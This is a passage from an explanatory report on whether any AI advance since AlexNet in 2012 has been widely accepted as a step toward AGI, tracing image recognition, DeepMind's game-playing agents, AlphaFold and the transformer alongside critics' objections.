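# Has any advance since deep learning in 2012 been widely accepted as a step toward AGI?

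## What would count as an accepted step toward general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. In 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet beat its rivals at recognizing objects in photographs, few researchers talked about building such a machine soon. Since then, companies and scientists have presented many advances as steps toward AGI, and other scientists, often equally qualified, have denied that they were. Some of this disagreement is about what the machines can do, but much of it arises because people use the word "step" to mean at least three different things.

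A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network may also handle examples that weren't in its training data. Deep learning is this procedure applied to a network with many layers. Reinforcement learning replaces the right answers with a reward signal, such as points in a game. A large language model (LLM) is a network that learns by predicting the next piece of text. "Scaling" means making a network larger and training it with more data and computation, without changing the basic method.

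Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known correct answers. Roitblat (2025) warns in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a score shows that a system reached a certain level of behavior but not how, because a trick that works only on that test can produce the same score as a method that works everywhere. This warning applies to nearly every dispute since 2012 over whether an advance was a step toward AGI.

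### Narrow machines and the term AGI

Machines have outperformed people at particular mental tasks for decades. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists Deep Blue, the computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, among several systems that outperform all humans in a single domain. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) notes that Google's search engine has surpassed any individual at recalling facts for at least ten years, yet nobody describes it as AGI. Such systems are narrow; Deep Blue, for example, could not have played checkers.

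Mark Gubrud made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The term did not spread from that article, which Goertzel heard about only some years after he had adopted the term himself. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and wrote to friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had rejected "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI",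 seemed needlessly insulting as a label for a machine that played chess as well as Deep Blue.

Researchers remember the rise of the term AGI differently. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal, by people who thought their colleagues had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work toward AGI and those supposedly making no progress, although many of the narrow projects, including game playing, later advanced the whole field. Researchers have therefore argued over what counts as a step toward AGI for about as long as the term has been popular.

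Deciding whether AGI exists yet requires a definition with a threshold, but calling something a step toward AGI requires only some idea of the direction. The field has not agreed on a threshold. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while Google describes it as matching them at most cognitive tasks. A system can fail every proposed test of AGI and still be a large step toward it, so refuting a company's claim to have built AGI does not show that the company made no progress. Nor does proof of real progress show that AGI is near.

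### Three senses of "step"

The field has no standard names for the different things people mean by a step toward AGI, so this report uses its own division into component, closeness and evidence.

- **Component:** the technique will be part of whatever AGI someone eventually builds, as the gasoline engine became part of the airplane.
- **Closeness:** the system stands nearer to AGI than earlier systems did, on a stated scale.
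- **Evidence:** the result should change a reasonable person's estimate of whether or when AGI will come.

Deep Blue played chess by searching a branching tree of possible moves and replies and choosing the line that came out best. Douglas Hofstadter and others had argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. According to Roitblat, programmers instead reduced chess to the much simpler problem of traversing a tree, for which they already had methods. Whether chess search was a component of AGI depends on whether AGI turns out to plan by searching ahead through possible actions, which nobody can settle today. In the component sense, then, we can judge a step with confidence only in hindsight. The best available proxy is whether later, more general systems keep using the technique.

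Whether an advance brings machines closer to general intelligence depends entirely on how closeness is measured. Deep Blue adds one to the number of intellectual tasks at which the best machine equals the best human, but nothing to the number of different tasks any single machine can manage. Roitblat doubts that a usable scale exists, since nobody has a quantitative way to estimate the remaining distance to general intelligence. Even on a sound scale, an advance could reduce that distance without helping anyone reach the goal. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who thinks that climbing Mount Everest is a good start on a trip to the moon. The climber is closer to the moon at the summit, but the climb has no chance of helping anyone get there.

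The evidence sense has some simple mathematics behind it. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives within thirty years, and E the chess victory. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right determines how much the estimate changes. Someone who shared Hofstadter's view would have thought a machine champion improbable while general intelligence was still far off, so the fraction would be well above 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fraction is 3 and this person began with a 10 percent chance of AGI within thirty years, or odds of 1 to 9. The victory raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Then the person learns that the machine won by searching a tree on fast hardware, which could happen just as easily with AGI a century away. The fraction drops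 to about 1 and the estimate returns to 10 percent. Something like this seems to have happened after 1997. According to the magazine American Heritage, once the excitement passed, most people took the match to show only that chess comes down to a mass of complex calculations.

Timing also affects whether an advance is accepted as a step toward general intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), compared that forecast with the field's actual record. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Someone who had believed Simon's forecast could have concluded from the match that AI was progressing more slowly than they had expected.

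The same program can be a step in none of the three senses if search turns out not to lead to general intelligence, closeness is measured by generality, and everyone expected the result. If closeness is instead measured by counting tasks, the program can be a step in that sense alone. It can also be a component of general intelligence without changing anyone's forecast.

### What wide acceptance would take

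"Widely accepted" here means that a large majority of relevant researchers, including many former doubters, agree that an advance is a step toward AGI.

A majority is the easiest of these to measure, because it only takes a survey. But a field recruits people who already believe in its methods, so a majority can form without any skeptic changing their mind. A majority can also be wrong even when its reasons are sensible. From the early 1990s to 2012, other machine-learning methods often outperformed neural networks, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says computer vision researchers were justified in believing that cleaner data and better hand-built features mattered far more than the choice of learning algorithm. A poll in 2010 would presumably have gone against neural networks, which prevailed in 2012.

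Agreement from former critics is harder to get and more informative than agreement from supporters, because the critics have to go back on what they said publicly about the limits of machines. Still, a few famous converts show little about what everyone else thinks. A convert may also concede less than the headlines suggest, for instance by accepting that a technique will be one component of AGI while still disagreeing about how near AGI is.

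Requiring that there be no serious dissent would be too strict. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Someone who holds that view cannot accept any machine, however impressive, as a step toward it. A lack of dissent would also be weak evidence of agreement, because people don't bother to dispute claims they find uninteresting.

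People can accept a result without accepting it as a step toward AGI. They agreed that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, but disagreed about what the victory meant. Two researchers who both call LLMs a step may also mean different things. One may mean that LLMs will be a part of AGI, and the other that LLMs have changed her forecast for AGI, so a tally of their answers could overstate how much they agree.

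### The first-step fallacy

Critics have long argued that early success is no reason to believe AI has taken a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects examples of the claims they dispute: admirers called Deep Blue the first step in a revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing computer Watson a "first step", and the language model GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence". She argues that such claims mistakenly assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress toward general intelligence. Dreyfus named this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

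Bar-Hillel's example was machine translation. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he recalls that the first year of research went so well that many of those involved felt a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over the next ten years, but it did not produce high-quality automatic translation. Dreyfus found the same pattern in chess, where the program written by Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960.

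Bar-Hillel's observation fits the arithmetic given earlier. If researchers solve the easy problems first, early success is about equally likely whether or not the hard problems can be solved. The fraction is close to 1, so early success shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, editors of an early anthology on AI, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus gave the famous reply that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon. (In the later version that Mitchell quotes, the climber is a monkey and the credit goes to Dreyfus's brother Stuart.) His reply drew on his theory that intelligent activities fall into separate areas. Digital computers could manage rote association and simple rule-bound problems, but everyday language and ill-defined problems required human abilities that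 he thought such machines could not have. If so, success in the first group would not be evidence of progress on the second. His logical point that a first step may not bring the goal closer does not depend on this theory, which has held up less well than the point itself.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) presents a current version of this argument. It argues that the requirements of general intelligence, including embodiment, causal reasoning and cultural transmission, sit at different levels of description and do not reduce to one another, so meeting one is not in itself progress on the others. Even if that is right, an advance can still be a step in the component sense, because it can meet one of the requirements. Improving a rocket's engine does not improve its guidance, but the rocket needs both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the opposite view and places machine intelligence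 on a continuum that runs past human level to a theoretical endpoint, "Universal AI". But a well-defined endpoint does not show that today's systems are on the way to it, which is the claim Dreyfus disputed.

Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the sharpest early reply to Dreyfus. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress and how much of it would refute his charge of stagnation. He also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the philosopher's paper was in press. His best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the limited ones of the first decade. Even if certain tasks were beyond the computers of the day, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

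Neural networks later proved Papert right, at least for some tasks. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) dates their first practical application to the late 1980s, when LeNet learned to recognize handwritten digits. Mitchell writes that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on fairly simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. The obstacles turned out to be largely practical. *Dive into Deep Learning* points to accelerator chips too weak for large networks and to training techniques that nobody had yet found. AlexNet, a convolutional network like LeNet, extended the early success more than twenty years later. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) calls AlexNet the first evidence that such networks could perform well on ImageNet, a large and historically difficult collection of photographs.

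This refutes any version of the fallacy that treats early success on easy cases as worthless. It does not show that recognizing photographs is a step toward AGI, or which of today's successes will extend to harder cases. Computers did eventually learn to translate, but through deep learning rather than the mechanical dictionaries that had raised the first hopes. This roughly fits Dreyfus's remark about alchemy, that people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they gave up the alchemists' methods and reached the level of the nucleus. In 1995 an outsider would have had trouble seeing that LeNet was more promising than the early translation programs, since both worked on simple cases and had stalled on hard ones. LeNet's basic method would go much further with more data and faster chips, but nobody could test this properly until around 2010.

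## Image recognition and game playing, 2012 to 2019

LeNet's method got a proper test in October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a photograph counted as an error only if all five of the program's guesses were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

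### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet has eight layers of adjustable weights. In the first five, each unit receives numbers from only a small patch of the layer below, and units across the picture share the same weights, so a detector for vertical edges in one corner works everywhere else too. LeNet already used this arrangement, called convolution. In the last three layers, each unit receives numbers from every unit in the layer below, and the final layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category. The whole network has about 60 million weights and 650,000 units.

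The group set the weights using backpropagation, a procedure that Hinton had published with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains it with a network that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The program starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. It uses the results to adjust each weight.

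The training set held about 1.2 million labeled photographs, which the group enlarged by adding shifted, mirrored and recolored copies. Training on so many pictures takes an enormous number of multiplications, but most of them don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (a chip designed for video games) can do thousands at once. Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics cards for five to six days. He split it between them because neither card had enough memory to hold all of it.

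Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that almost all computer vision research had switched to neural networks by 2013, whereas in 2007 two papers on deep learning had seemed too many for one conference. *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, 2012) described a neural network that Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng had trained on 16,000 computers to sort pictures into 20,000 categories. It was right only 15.8 percent of the time, but that was 70 percent better than the best earlier system.

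### Was deep learning itself accepted as a step?

Not everyone accepted even deep learning as a step toward AGI. In November 2012, a month after the contest, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked in The Newyorker, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* He answered that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. This is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy with a ladder in place of the tree. Marcus thought the networks were a long way from using abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for. But he was already willing to accept deep learning as a component, and pointed out that the most powerful AI systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, used techniques like it as one element among many.

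Five years later Marcus set out ten concerns in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Most of them stem from one problem, which he had first demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0. The networks correctly copied even numbers they hadn't seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, they returned 14. Their training had never required them to output a 1 as the last digit. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in the gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and that AGI would need other techniques as well.

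He argued that modern networks still failed in this way. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a short passage of text. When they added a single irrelevant sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. But Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique except deep learning. Even if a network can only fill in gaps between its examples, one can try to fix its failures by collecting so many examples that few real problems lie outside them. Marcus thought this hopeless for something as open-ended as language. Only experiments could settle this, and in January 2018 nobody had tried it at anything like the scale that followed.

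Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, distinguished in Communications of the ACM in 2018 between systems that reason with a model of the world and systems that only fit a function, meaning a rule that turns an input into an output. Deep learning is the second kind. Researchers had been surprised to learn that some abilities people associate with thought, such as recognizing objects, need only a well-fitted function. Darwiche considered this finding remarkable, but he thought it was about the problems rather than about neural networks, because researchers had known for decades that neural networks could represent almost any function.

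He also thought the field had lowered its standards. Early work on machine translation served government intelligence, where a mistake could cause a political crisis, so researchers measured how far a program fell short of perfection. Someone reading a foreign web page is happy with anything better than no translation. Progress by the newer standard was real and commercially valuable, but it didn't necessarily bring machines closer to understanding text, which was the early researchers' goal. And many animals can see and navigate better than the machines of 2018, without having anything like human intelligence.

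Darwiche's finding can also support the opposite conclusion. If vision and translation needed less reasoning than experts had assumed, other abilities might too. Darwiche accepted this possibility and said that only time would tell, but he preferred to compare deep learning with the expert systems of the 1980s. These programs, built from hand-written rules, had also outperformed specialists at some tasks before researchers discovered how few tasks they suited.

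Pioneers of deep learning also had doubts. In 2017, Hinton said that the future depended on some graduate student who was deeply suspicious of everything Hinton had said. In the same month, he complained to MIT Technology Review that most conference papers made minor variations on existing methods instead of examining their deficiencies. The magazine suggested that AI might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning, because its central idea was more than thirty years old.

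Ten years after the contest, VentureBeat interviewed both sides. Hinton said that deep learning had succeeded beyond his wildest dreams. Yann LeCun, who built LeNet and was by then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that progress was accelerating, and Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, called the decade a phenomenal revolution. Marcus said that deep learning had brought AI no closer to general intelligence than it was in 2012, because causal understanding, language understanding and reasoning had hardly advanced. The linguist Emily Bender accepted that 2012 had brought real breakthroughs in labeling images, but she dismissed any grander claim as hype.

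Even the enthusiasts made modest claims about AGI. LeCun disagreed that the only remaining task was to make the models bigger, and he had recently published a plan for machine intelligence that explained why current approaches would not reach human level. Li said she never wanted to think of today's deep learning as the end of AI exploration.

Deep learning comes close to wide acceptance in the component sense. Gary Marcus, its best-known critic, wrote in 2018 that researchers need not abandon it, only treat it as one tool among many, and LeCun's view was similar. But in 2022, Hinton and Marcus still disagreed completely about whether it had brought machines closer to general intelligence. For the evidence sense, a survey in 2012 and 2013 collected experts' forecasts of human-level AI, but one survey isn't enough to tell whether AlexNet had changed those forecasts.

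### DeepMind's Atari agent

AlexNet only labels pictures. DeepMind, a London company that Shane Legg had founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, combined the same kind of network with reinforcement learning to produce an agent, a program that chooses actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested this agent, which they named the deep Q-network (DQN), on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980.

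The program shrinks the last four frames of the game to gray images of 84 by 84 pixels. A convolutional network turns these into one number for each possible joystick action, of which each game has between 4 and 18. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates how many points the program will collect from now on if it takes action a on screen s and plays well afterwards, with later points counting for less than immediate ones. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but it takes some actions at random to discover things it would otherwise never try. Every action is random at the start of training, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten after a million frames.

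Nobody tells the program what the right value of Q is, so it has to work out its own targets. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives r points and finds itself on a new screen s′. The target for the action it took is

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available on the new screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. To take invented figures, suppose that moving left earns nothing immediately, that the network puts the best action on the next screen at 10, and that γ is 0.99. The target is 9.9. If the network had valued moving left at 7, the program adjusts the weights so that its estimate moves up toward 9.9. Over millions of repetitions, the value of scoring a point spreads backward to the earlier moves that made it possible.

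Researchers already knew most of this method, and knew that it tended to fail when combined with a neural network. Successive frames look almost the same, and the agent's behavior determines what it sees next. If it starts to favor moving left, nearly all of its new examples come from the left side of the screen, and its estimates can diverge. Mnih and colleagues addressed this by storing the last million steps and training on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind later switched replay off, performance fell sharply.

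In 2013 the agent outperformed all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later DeepMind published results for 49 games in Nature. The agent had the same network design and settings for every game, and received only the pixels, the score and the list of available actions. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that it beat previous machine-learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's level on more than half. They calculated these percentages as

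100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so an agent that presses buttons at random gets 0 and one that equals the tester gets 100. Cognitive scientists who criticized DQN nonetheless credited it with human-level performance or better on 29 of the games, apparently counting 75 percent as human level. A stricter threshold would give fewer.

Kumaran and Hassabis described DQN as the first general-purpose learning agent that could handle a wide range of challenging tasks directly from pixels. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also treats the link from raw pixels to actions as a major achievement. Deep Blue had no comparable ability, since its programmers had built it only for chess. But DQN's generality was in its training method. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games, and a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Boxing.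 DQN was much closer to AGI than anything before it in how many tasks one learning procedure could handle, but barely closer in how many tasks a single trained system could do.

### Frostbite and altered Breakout

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) used the game to compare how DQN and people learn. A professional tester had practiced for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or roughly 924 hours of play, and revisited each frame about eight more times through experience replay, but it still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

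Improved versions of DQN reached 83 and then 96 percent of the professional tester's score, but they still learned slowly. One of them scored below 3.5 percent after two hours, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play, and 46 percent after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practicing for no more than 20 minutes, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in their best sessions, compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

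One could object that the comparison is unfair, because people come to Frostbite already knowing that one can fall into water and that bears are dangerous, whereas DQN started with random weights. This difference was largely Lake and colleagues' point. They argued that people learn quickly because they start with concepts such as objects and agents and use them to build a model of each new situation. The disagreement is over whether a machine should get those concepts from its designers or from learning on many other tasks. By 2016, learning on other tasks had produced only modest benefits.

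In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero, which built on DeepMind's later game-playing programs, on 26 Atari games with only two hours of play on each. Its median score was 109 percent of the human level. DQN's need for so much data was therefore not a fixed limit of deep reinforcement learning, at least for games like these.

Lake and colleagues' second objection, which faster learning does not answer, was that DQN cannot switch goals as people can. Their examples of new goals in Frostbite included getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, and beating a friend by only a few points so as not to embarrass them. A person can switch to any of these at once, but DQN estimates only how many points an action will bring, so it has to be retrained for each one. Even changing the colors of the objects would ruin its performance.

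Researchers at the company Vicarious tested this kind of inflexibility in *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017). They tried A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN, on variations of Breakout, the game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Marcus reports that A3C failed after changes as small as moving the paddle to a different height or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own system, which represented the game as objects with causal effects on one another, transferred to the variations much better. They argued that learning causes from limited data is essential on the path to general intelligence.

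These results bear on DQN's most famous behavior, tunneling in Breakout. It learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out. According to a popular video, the system "realizes" that tunneling works best. Marcus objected that it had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, only responses that worked in the exact circumstances of its training. DeepMind's own measurements show that the agent did anticipate, at least to some extent, the points a tunnel would bring. Its estimate of future points rose from about 17 early on to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and to above 23 afterward. This is still compatible with Marcus's interpretation, because an estimate can be accurate in ordinary Breakout and useless once somebody moves the paddle.

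Marcus, who was sympathetic to Vicarious's schema networks, noted that they were apparently not general enough to play as many different games as DeepMind's system. In 2017 researchers could build either an agent that handled variations on one game or a method that learned dozens of games separately, but they had no agreed way to decide which was closer to AGI.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The board game Go was a harder target. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. With that many moves, searching the way Deep Blue had was infeasible. Go also has no simple equivalent of counting the pieces in chess, so it is difficult to write a rule for judging who is winning.

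DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems. One network, the policy network, looked at a position and gave each move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network, the value network, estimated the probability of winning from a position. The two networks guided a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program explored thousands of possible continuations, at each point preferring the move a with the largest value of

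Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the continuations explored so far through that move, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. (AlphaGo's successors used this version, which is very similar to the original.) At first the search tries the moves to which the policy network gives the highest probability. As N(a) grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q(a). When the search ends, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

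AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver and colleagues wrote in Nature that experts had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. In the evidence sense, this is an important difference from Deep Blue, which won thirty years later than Herbert Simon had predicted. An advance that comes ten years early gives anyone who made the usual forecast a reason to reconsider it, if only about how quickly this kind of method improves, but not necessarily a reason to revise a forecast for AGI by the same amount. LeCun welcomed the result but compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. He said the cake itself was learning without labels or rewards, which nobody yet knew how to do.

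Over the next four years DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from the program.

| System | Games | Human knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | none yet: it used human games, hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | human games and hand-designed descriptions |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | the symmetries of the Go board |
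| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | the rules, when searching ahead |

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, starting with random moves. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. At each position, the program ran the tree search, which usually found better moves than the network alone. It then trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner. As the network improved, the search improved too, giving the network better moves to imitate. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

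AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and soon became stronger than the best specialized programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. As with DQN, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

MuZero looked ahead without using the game's rules. Its predecessors had used a perfect simulator to find the position that would follow a move. MuZero instead learned three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the second predicts how that list will change after a given action and what reward will follow, and the third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero equaled AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games, bringing together DeepMind's research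 on board games and video games.

### How much did these systems learn for themselves?

Darwiche denied that AlphaGo was evidence for neural networks at all. He pointed out that it was a hybrid of two networks and techniques that researchers had been developing for at least fifty years, such as tree search and learning from self-play. He praised it for combining, in his terms, functions with a model. He thought it was an open question whether a single function could play Go at a competitive level.

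DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero reports playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 400 means about ten wins for every loss. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, rated 3,055, only a little below the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui using search. A fitted function could therefore come close to professional strength, which is more than Darwiche's article would lead one to expect. But search added over 2,000 points, so he was right that the champion was not just a network.

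Marcus developed a related criticism in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus replied that the program had a lot of built-in structure that did not come from data. The programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules of Go and a convolutional network suited to a grid, and the program also exploited the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. He saw AlphaGo Zero as support for his view that learning works best when it starts from well-chosen built-in structure.

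AlphaZero had already dropped the symmetries, and MuZero later dropped the rules from its search. The remaining built-in structure, mainly convolution and tree search, is useful far beyond Go, which weakens the suggestion that DeepMind's success depended on building in knowledge of particular games. It doesn't refute Marcus's main claim, because he never said the built-in structure had to be game-specific. By 2019 the two sides differed mostly over how much structure general intelligence would need. Marcus wanted a fairly rich set of built-in concepts, including objects, causes and places, while DeepMind's results suggested that much less was enough for games.

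However, games suit this sort of learning unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to a robot in a kitchen. Marcus observed that Go's rules never change, unlike those of politics or economics. AlphaGo Zero could also easily play millions of games against itself, and each one ended with a clear winner.

Silver and three other leading reinforcement-learning researchers, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, nonetheless argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that the approach could lead all the way to AGI. They gave the example of a squirrel that tries only to obtain food. To do this well in a complicated world, it needs to see, remember where it buried its nuts, plan for the winter and deal with other squirrels. No one has to specify these abilities as separate goals, because they all serve a single one. Similarly, Go researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as different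 problems, while AlphaZero learned all of them by trying to win. The four researchers hypothesized that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximization of reward. If so, a sufficiently powerful learning agent in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), objecting to the assumption that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. People balance conflicting goals, such as speed and safety, and their priorities change. An agent that tracks several rewards separately can adjust to new priorities, but one trained only on their sum may have to learn again. This is similar to the Frostbite objection about new goals.

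Simple rewards also can't express some goals. Suppose we want an agent to turn the same way at every junction, whether left or right. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the maximum possible reward from every starting point, then both turns must be equally good at each junction, so an agent that mixes them also earns the maximum. No reward that depends only on the current junction and turn can prevent this. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved results of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). The problem disappears if the reward can depend on what the agent did earlier, so it limits how one designs a reward but doesn't refute the hypothesis.

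The more serious difficulty is practical. *Reward Is Enough* doesn't say how much experience an agent would need, and explicitly offers no guarantee about it. Evolution arguably did produce general intelligence by something like trial and error, but it had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet. A method that is sufficient in principle could still take too long to be usable. DQN still played Frostbite badly after 924 hours of play. Later agents learned Atari games far faster, but that is weak evidence about environments that don't display a score. Someone could therefore accept the paper's whole argument without changing their forecast for AGI.

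### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result, provoked much less argument of this kind. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical units, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. It won the field's blind prediction contest in 2018. A redesigned version won again in 2020, with many predictions about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

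Few people called AlphaFold a step toward AGI. It solves one problem, predicting protein structures, with a network designed around the geometry of proteins and trained on structures that biologists had already determined. Playing Breakout is trivial by comparison, but DQN featured much more in debates about general intelligence because the same design could also learn other Atari games, such as Boxing and Space Invaders.

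## Language models and the case for scale, 2017 to 2022

DeepMind's training methods worked for dozens of games, but each network they produced could usually play only one. The first networks to do many different jobs with a single set of weights came from language research. They used a design that researchers, mostly at Google, had published in 2017 as a better way to translate English into German and French.

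### The transformer

Until then, the leading translation programs mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They can't start on the tenth word until they have finished the ninth, which wastes most of a graphics processor's speed. Connections between distant words are also hard to learn, because information from the first word has to last through 49 updates to affect the fiftieth.

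Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. In their network, the transformer, every word draws directly on every other through a calculation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with another word's key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these totals into shares that sum to 1, with higher totals getting larger shares. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, weighted by the shares. For a whole passage at once, this is

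Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in each key. (Dividing by √d keeps the totals small enough for training to work well.)

In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", suppose the query for "it" scores 2 against "dog", 1 against "ball" and 0 against "chased" (these figures are invented). Ignoring the other words, softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the dog. Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys until the shares help with the task.

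A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as there are words, while an attention layer handles all the words in a fixed number of steps. But an attention layer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the comparisons. The larger of the group's two main models trained in three and a half days on eight processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

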